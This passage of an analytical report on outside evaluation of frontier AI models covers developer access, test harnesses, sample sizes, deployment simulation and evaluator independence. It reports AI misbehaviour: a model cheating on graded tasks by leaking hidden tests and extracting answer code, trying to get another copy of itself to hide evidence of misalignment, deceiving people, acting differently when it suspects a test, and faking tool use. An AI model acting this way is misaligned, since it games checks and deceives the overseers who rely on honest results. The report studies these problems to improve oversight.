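When reviewing the chapter on automated research, METR could also use data from its closer study of the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer with only the report would have found it much harder to reach that conclusion.

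### Usage data that researchers cannot read

Developers also hold records of millions of people's conversations with their models. Outsiders could learn a lot from these conversations, but many are private. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) described a pilot in which three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, studied such data without reading any conversations. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted.

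Each team wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude answered the questions for each of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The software then grouped similar answers and dropped any group with too few people or conversations, and Claude wrote a description of each remaining group. Anthropic's staff checked the results before sharing them, and the teams saw only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

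The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, such as work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggested that newer models save people more time, while Oxford's early results linked how people felt to how Claude behaved. In early December 2026, Anthropic's page linked to Stanford's write-up and listed the other two as still in progress.

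With samples this large, chance hardly affects the percentages. For a feature present in half of the conversations, the standard error is about a tenth of a percentage point:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 250,000) = 0.001

A larger problem is that Claude may misjudge the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to criticise every conversation, it will find something, however small. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear statements of harm, so Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice".

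Even a modest rate of false alarms can be very misleading when real problems are rare. If 1% of the 250,000 conversations contain a real problem, there are 2,500 to find. If Claude finds all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it adds 12,375 false alarms, and only about one in six flagged conversations has a real problem:

2,500 / (2,500 + 12,375) ≈ 0.17

Researchers would normally catch such mistakes by reading a sample of the conversations. The teams could do this only with WildChat, a public collection of conversations they first used to test their questions. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's customers do, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

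In an earlier check of the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That check covered only questions about a conversation's topic. Nobody had tested how well Claude judges its own behaviour or a person's emotions, which the Oxford study depends on. For its own study, METR did compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with times from an earlier study of software developers, and found that the two were correlated.

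Anthropic also withheld or edited some of the results, mainly those describing how people got around its safeguards. This affected 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, not counting the Oxford question it removed. Anthropic told the teams what it had changed and why.

To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify people from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which will protect people better but hide more rare uses.

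The pilot covered only individual customers' accounts, so it can't show how businesses use Claude. The teams couldn't run the tool themselves or ask new questions whenever a result surprised them, because Anthropic had to repeat the privacy review for each dataset. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive and had not decided how far it could expand it.

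## What access changes in an experiment

To test a model, an evaluator has to form a hypothesis, choose a comparison, decide how many samples to take, build a harness and interpret the result. Access affects all of these steps, but access that helps with one may not help with another.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. If the developer reveals how much virology the training data contained and in which languages, the evaluator can narrow the hypothesis to what the model is most likely to have learned. If the model then fails the test, the evaluator needs a comparison to find out why. With access to the system prompt, for example, they can check whether the model lacked the knowledge or was following an instruction not to share it.

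Evaluators may want to repeat a test months later, which they can do only if the developer keeps the same version available after an update. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* favours this stable access, partly because it makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

### How METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable measurement

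When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to key parts of the questionnaire from METR's report on four companies. OpenAI also shared scores on other benchmarks and reports of incidents inside the company.

METR ran its standard software tasks, and Sol cheated on them unusually often. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

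The table shows the time horizons that resulted from different ways of counting these attempts, with their confidence intervals.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success can make the model look too strong, because finding a bug in a test doesn't show that the model could do the work. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

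METR trusted none of these figures, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR's conclusion relied more on OpenAI's own results than on METR's measurement. That is a weakness, but cheating by the model is unlikely to have misled METR, because undetected cheating would normally raise benchmark scores and make the model look more capable. Deliberate underperformance could have misled METR, because it would lower OpenAI's scores too.

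The incident reports supported METR's separate judgement that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour. According to OpenAI's reports, Sol had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment, and had tried more often to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR could not have learned about these incidents from its own tests of the model.

METR's summary doesn't link the railfree version or the Codex guide to either judgement. Both may have helped with the testing, but a list of supplied items doesn't show which ones affected the conclusion. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions and prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so an evaluator with more time could vary the wording and see whether the cheating stops.

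### The same model with two harnesses

A guide to the developer's harness can be valuable, because the harness can matter more than the model's reasoning effort. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model plays simple turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing a model's memory. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction, so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

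| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

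OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

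OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the model didn't cause the low score. It also reported the two changes together, so the headline result doesn't show how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's later results with Astra, on games that are not public, support OpenAI's main point.

The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models under the same conditions. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should care more about the higher score, because customers and attackers can use the developer's memory tools too. But the adapter preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so using it makes the evaluator more reliant on the developer.

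Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the mixed comparison overstated its lead by 37 points.

### How many samples an evaluator needs

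An evaluator who sees only a model's answers has to estimate probabilities by counting. Suppose a model gives one particular answer to a prompt with probability p = 0.001, and the evaluator wants the standard error to be 20% of that figure. With n samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the evaluator needs:

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.2²) = 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.04) ≈ 25,000

Only about 25 of those samples will contain the answer. Halving the error would take 100,000 samples.

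With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the figure directly. A model chooses its tokens one at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives each a 10% chance, then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

This replaces 25,000 samples with one calculation, but only when the answer has fixed wording. A model can phrase harmful advice in countless ways, and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

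The gain in an ordinary multiple-choice test is smaller but still useful. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a test whose questions range evenly in difficulty. Two-thirds of the variance in the score comes from chance in the model's answers, and an evaluator can remove it by using token probabilities. On 100 questions, this cuts the standard error from 5 percentage points to about 2.9. The rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions, so the evaluator can reduce it only by adding more.

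Evaluators can often turn down the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, without seeing any probabilities. According to the paper, this shortcut also changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

Token probabilities also don't show how many prompts would trigger a behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when random prompts produce no examples of the behaviour, the evaluator can't tell a chance of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

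Researchers are trying to estimate such small probabilities from a model's activations. A model produces a particular word when the activations in its last layer give that word a higher score than any other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the probability of a word as the probability that the activations meet this condition, and studies events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An evaluator would need access to the model's internals to use the method. So far it applies only to a single word, which is a long way from predicting whether a model would help with an attack.

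### Comparing teams with different access

The best evidence on what access contributes would come from giving evaluators the same problem but different amounts of access. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 auditing game that did this, in which teams had to find a hidden objective in a language model. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts through an interface did not.

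This result is direct evidence that deeper access can reveal something black-box testing misses. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference. Teams also differ in skill and luck, and one failure doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved with black-box access.

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much access an audit needs, and whether more data or computing power could replace it. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as a simulated auditor. They varied three things:

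- Access, from the model's output alone to its output scores and then its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- Data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor.
- Compute, which they measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

The researchers trained probes for each combination of access and data and recorded the best result. These results form a performance surface, where position shows the auditor's resources and height shows the quality of the audit. A level curve joins combinations that work equally well, like a contour line on a map. If an auditor can give up some access, add data and stay on the same curve, the two are interchangeable there. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access makes no difference.

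The team applied the method to three tasks. In the first, the probe had to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. In the second, it had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

For swapped answers and lies, the researchers measured how well the probe separated dishonest answers from honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

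| Task | Gain from more access | Gain from more data | Gain from a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with medium or large probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting swapped answers | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | Little after about 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by at most 0.01 per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

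More access did little for the fairness task because the gap being measured, a difference between two averages, depends only on the model's outputs. To estimate it more accurately, an auditor mostly needs more outputs.

With access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe did no better than guessing at detecting swapped answers, however much data it had. The middle hidden layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input helped again, so an auditor who stopped at the middle layer would have missed the improvement. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost.

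For lies, most of the benefit came from a single hidden layer. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 for a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. The pattern varied between models. With Mistral's model, scores kept improving as deeper layers were added, and more data could replace access to those layers.

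The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. They had been trained on cases in which the system prompt told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind but 0.67 on others. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it would normally give, Llama's probe scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing. More access made the probes slightly worse on this kind of lie, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

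This matters for real audits because nobody can give an evaluator labelled examples of every kind of lie a new model might produce. Goyal and colleagues had the correct answers for training, and they chose the best of 64 runs at each point on their maps, so the heights are optimistic. The classifiers in the fairness and swapped-answer tasks took only five inputs and had three small hidden layers. Information can be hidden in far more places in a large language model, which may have no equivalent of the layer that helped in these classifiers.

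The simulated auditor also couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer, fine-tune the model or read its training data. A skilled human auditor might get more out of deep access than these probes did. The study therefore supports setting access separately for each task more strongly than it supports any particular level of access.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Access to a model's hidden layers might also help evaluators deal with evaluation awareness. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators can no longer test reliably for deception without seeing inside the model.

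Several recent models have remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the evaluator will underestimate how often it misbehaves outside tests. Some of this awareness may never appear in the chain of thought, so reading the reasoning isn't enough to rule it out. Apollo therefore concludes that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result.

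Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators at least the raw chain of thought, activations, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses internal controls to make its model less aware of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have equivalent controls. It also wants them to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo tests models for leading developers and would benefit from these changes, but its evidence can be judged separately from that interest.

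There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether records of the model's work came from a test or from real use. The copies identified at least 98.9% of records from ordinary tests and wrongly flagged 5.4% of real conversations as tests. They seem to have recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

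But a model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it while working. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% for real conversations. Awareness is clearly a problem in such tests, but these figures don't show that it is always present.

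The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. They edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation.

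However, the experiment covers only one model, and it did not need white-box access. The researchers had to edit the chain of thought, which black-box access normally doesn't allow, but a developer could allow this editing through an interface without revealing any activations.

Apollo's case for access to activations depends on models having awareness that they don't write down. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that translates activations into words. It found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness in the written reasoning. If the tools were accurate, an evaluator who read only the written reasoning would have missed most of the awareness. But the lie-detection results are a reason for caution, because a probe that works on familiar examples can fail on new ones.

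Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns related to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour then became more common. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment with prompts alone, which is a good reason to give them the same tools. They would also need to suppress unrelated patterns for comparison, because interfering with a model's activations could itself change the model's behaviour.

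Apollo is therefore right that evaluators need deeper access to measure a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, and that a developer shouldn't keep a better test to itself. Its claim that this awareness distorts every black-box result goes further than the evidence supports. Evaluators can also try to make the test harder to recognise, which depends more on having realistic conversations than on access to the model's internals.

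### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Its staff take real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the proportion of bad replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

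OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same as the 5.4% of real ones. The method therefore avoids most of the clues that let a model recognize ordinary tests, without changing the model's activations.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lies about using tools. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, their simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts.

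The method was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and think better engineering could fix many of them.

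OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The team fixed them before looking at the real results, which protects against adjusting them to fit. But they included a change to the software made after GPT-5.4 came out, so they don't fully show what OpenAI could have predicted before release.

The method can't rule out rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including even one case:

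1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

AI agents are also harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. OpenAI gave that model the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. An AI judge then tried to pick the real record from a pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model didn't have this help.

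### What outsiders can do without private conversations

Outside evaluators don't have these conversations or records. To see how much this matters, OpenAI's researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that also served as practice material in Anthropic's usage-data pilot.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could learn roughly which problems are common, but would often rank two similar models incorrectly.

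Outsiders usually lack the raw chain of thought too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested what happened when the grader couldn't read it. For misaligned behaviour, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for cases where a model concealed its uncertainty, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. Evaluators who ask for the chain of thought should therefore say which behaviour they want to measure.

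WildChat was much less useful for agent behaviours, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about 3% of those in the sample consist only of a greeting. Better access to the model wouldn't solve this, because evaluators lack realistic material to test it on.

A public collection lets outsiders compare different developers' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four developers, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that this judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed when they switched to o3, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. An independent evaluator could repeat the comparison with judges from several companies.

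To use the method before a release, an outsider would still need early access and permission to send a very large number of queries. If a model misbehaves in about 0.003% of its replies, an evaluator needs 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Outsiders also can't tell how accurate their forecasts are without the real rates, which only the developer can measure. OpenAI has compared forecasts with real rates for its own models, but WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT and may be less representative of how people use other companies' products. Other developers could check this by running the same comparison on their private data and publishing the forecast errors.

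## Conflicts of interest and dependence

An evaluator that needs a developer's models, documents and data has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. This could lead it to soften its reports or avoid awkward subjects. Judging whether that happens requires distinguishing between conflict of interest, dependence, bias and error, which people often confuse.

### Four separate problems

Conflict of interest and dependence describe an evaluator's position, while bias and error describe its results. Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and an error is any wrong result, whatever its cause.

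Suppose an evaluator estimates how often ten models help with cyberattacks, and better tests later show that all ten estimates were wrong. If five were too high and five too low, the errors show no bias. If nine were too low, bias is likely, since chance alone would produce nine or more low estimates only about 1% of the time. But the bias may have a cause other than money, such as a test harness that often crashes and makes every model look weak.

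A researcher who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest, even if she never needs the developer's help. A laboratory that takes no fee but relies on early access is dependent on the developer, which usually creates a conflict of interest too, because the laboratory wants to keep its access. The researcher can resolve her conflict by selling her shares, but the laboratory needs a guarantee of access or a way to work without it. Neither remedy helps find a bug in the test harness, so a second team still needs to repeat the test.

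### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on at least five things: who selects the evaluator, who sets the scope, who chooses the methods, who pays, and who can end the relationship. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. When OpenAI commissions an independent evaluation, it decides whom to invite and offers to pay, while the outside team applies its own methods. METR takes no payment, but it doesn't always choose the subject of its evaluations. It disclosed that an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring.

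*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides authority over an evaluation into two kinds. Design authority is control over what the evaluation tests and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

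In the African projects, evaluators who had design authority but not infrastructure authority were never more than partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count evaluators as fully independent only if they can criticise a system without risking their infrastructure. The distinction is still useful because a developer can give an evaluator complete freedom over its methods and still decide whether there will be another evaluation.

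Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control even what evaluators assess and how people interpret the results, but this understates how much freedom some evaluators have over their methods.

### The argument from dependence

The worry about dependence can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators need continued access to developers' models and information.
2. Developers can withdraw that access.
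3. Developers prefer favourable findings.
4. Evaluators will therefore soften their findings or choose less awkward topics.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their future access.

Evaluators who study unreleased models need continued access, because only the developer has those models. METR also uses free tokens from developers for its own research and engineering, according to its description of its partnerships, so losing them would disrupt more than its evaluations. But a lot of useful work doesn't need special access. Anyone can test a released model, and the three risk assessments METR did without company involvement all covered models that anyone can download. An evaluator that lost early access could still do this kind of work, but it could not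 warn anyone before a release or study how the company uses AI internally.

Developers can withdraw an evaluator's access unless a contract or law stops them. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, and that it did not yet have any. A developer can also reduce access without openly ending the relationship. It can supply the next model a week later than it did the last one, or leave out the chain of thought, and outsiders may never learn why.

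A developer that cut off a respected evaluator after a critical report would damage its own reputation, which gives the evaluator some protection. A small firm has far less of this protection than a well-known organisation such as METR, because it could lose a contract without anyone noticing.

Developers have reasons to prefer favourable findings. A bad finding can delay a release, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety problems can lead to a media backlash. But developers also need accurate tests, because unknowingly releasing a model that attacks customers' computers would harm the company too. The Anthropic employee who invited METR to attack the company's monitoring presumably wanted to find its weaknesses.

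A company can want both accurate findings in private and favourable ones in public. Its need for accurate tests therefore does more to protect the accuracy of what evaluators tell the company than of what they tell the public.

METR has provided the most direct evidence on whether dependence on developers leads evaluators to soften their work. In its report on four companies, METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with developers affected both the study's design and smaller decisions, and gave the silent exit option as an example. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

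METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak, irrelevant claims is normal good practice, so the example shows little. The silent exit is more troubling because it kept relevant information from readers.

The best evidence against this concern is that METR has published critical reports without losing its access. METR's *Updates* page shows that, after its critical reports on Anthropic in March and May 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September and reviewed two chapters of the company's next risk report. METR also reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June, and in October it published a report on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

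So an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. These reports are weaker evidence against subtler effects, because readers can't see which topics METR chose not to study or which companies never invited it. METR is also better known and better funded than most evaluators, so it may find it easier to criticise developers.

Evaluators also have reputations to protect. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. But this only discourages evaluators from softening their findings if others can detect it. When most of the evidence is secret, readers may not be able to tell a softened report from an honest favourable one.

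### Four ways to pay for an evaluation

Each source of money makes the evaluator dependent on someone, though not always on the developer.

| Source | Example | What the evaluator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Apollo Research's contracts | The next contract |
| Computing credits from the developer | METR's free tokens | The ability to run large tests |
| Philanthropy | Grants to METR and Epoch AI | The next grant |
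| Public money | METR's contract with the European AI Office | The contract or its budget |

**Fees.** Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Treating fees and grants differently makes sense because a fee pays for defined work, while a grant could reward general goodwill.

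OpenAI's promise not to link payment to results removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but an evaluator may still worry that unfavorable ones would lose it future work. Readers may also find it hard to learn how large the fees are. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator with such a contract might need the company's permission to disclose its fee.

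**Credits.** Donated credits can be worth a lot: an attacker used about $600,000 of METR's in three weeks. The developer can withdraw them, so Adan and colleagues treat credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, but grants as under its control while the funding lasts. Evaluators with enough money can use it instead of credits. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a $600,000 grant for computing.

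**Philanthropy.** METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, and its later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

If METR used credits all year at the same rate as the thief, buying them would cost about $10 million:

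$600,000 ÷ 3 weeks × 52 weeks ≈ $10 million

METR could therefore probably pay for its own credits, at least for a few years. But it still can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees to sell it.

Evaluators can also come to depend on a donor. Coefficient Giving made five grants to Epoch AI between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling about $34.6 million. A donor that gives this much can influence which subjects an evaluator studies, even if it never comments on a result. The donor has less reason than a developer to want a particular model to look safe, unless its own wealth depends on AI companies.

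**Public money.** The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR, and METR gets a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which it advises on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Public money frees an evaluator from depending on the developer's money, but governments have their own aims. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome a damaging report about one of them, and a new government may cut the budget.

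### Shares, and staff who change sides

Owning shares in a developer can create a conflict of interest for an individual evaluator, no matter who pays their employer. An evaluator who owns $1 million of shares in a developer and expects a critical report to lower the share price by 2% would expect to lose $20,000 by publishing it. If they instead had $10,000 in an index fund with 3% of its money in the developer, they would expect to lose $6.

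Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose any they own. They would not exclude all shareholders, since so many AI experts own such shares that too few would be left. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. Apollo has a stricter rule that keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.

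Donors can also own shares in AI developers. Beth Barnes of METR once wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free model access and donations from developers' employees as examples. At the time, METR accepted such donations except from senior decision-makers, and kept the total below half of its funding. It now refuses all donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. This is an improvement, because an employee's wealth may depend heavily on the employer's success.

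Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Barnes explained that METR must compete with developers' pay to hire researchers who might otherwise work for them. METR needs these researchers to judge complicated arguments about how developers train their models. But an evaluator from this group may be criticising a company where they hope to work next or still have friends.

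Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Where a long ban would exclude too many experts, they suggest letting recent AI company employees do a narrow technical task as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, as it has in financial auditing.

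The argument for cooling-off periods draws mainly on finance and information security, where they are standard. A former employee may also be harsher than other evaluators, especially after leaving in a dispute, and cooling-off periods would reduce that bias too.

### Rivals and suppliers as evaluators

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither needed the other's money, and each had its own staff, computers and methods. By those measures, they were less dependent than almost any nonprofit evaluator.

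They also had a conflict of interest, because each could gain customers if the other's models looked unsafe. A favourable finding about a rival is therefore easier to believe than an unfavourable one. An evaluator hoping for another contract has the opposite incentive, to make the client's models look safe.

However, each company knew the other was testing its models too, which may have encouraged both to be polite. They also share an interest in persuading governments that the industry can check itself. Cross-tests can still reveal faults, but it takes an evaluator from outside the industry to check whether both companies are neglecting the same danger.

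A different problem arises when an evaluator also supplies test environments. Irregular built the environments in which Anthropic tested its models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among its examples of published outside work. Serving both companies is not improper, but Irregular would be reviewing its own product if it had to judge the reliability of tests that used its environments. The misunderstanding that let Anthropic's models reach the internet shows why a different firm should do that review.

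Fees from other services can also make an evaluator more dependent on a developer. A firm that earns $300,000 from auditing a developer and $3 million from advising it has ten times as much to lose in advisory fees as in audit fees, even if the audit fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues want firms to keep strict boundaries between auditing and other services such as consulting.

Developers may also help create their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture in 2026 to spin out an evaluation practice. If that practice assessed Anthropic's models, Anthropic would have helped select its evaluator before any contract began.

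### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose the auditors

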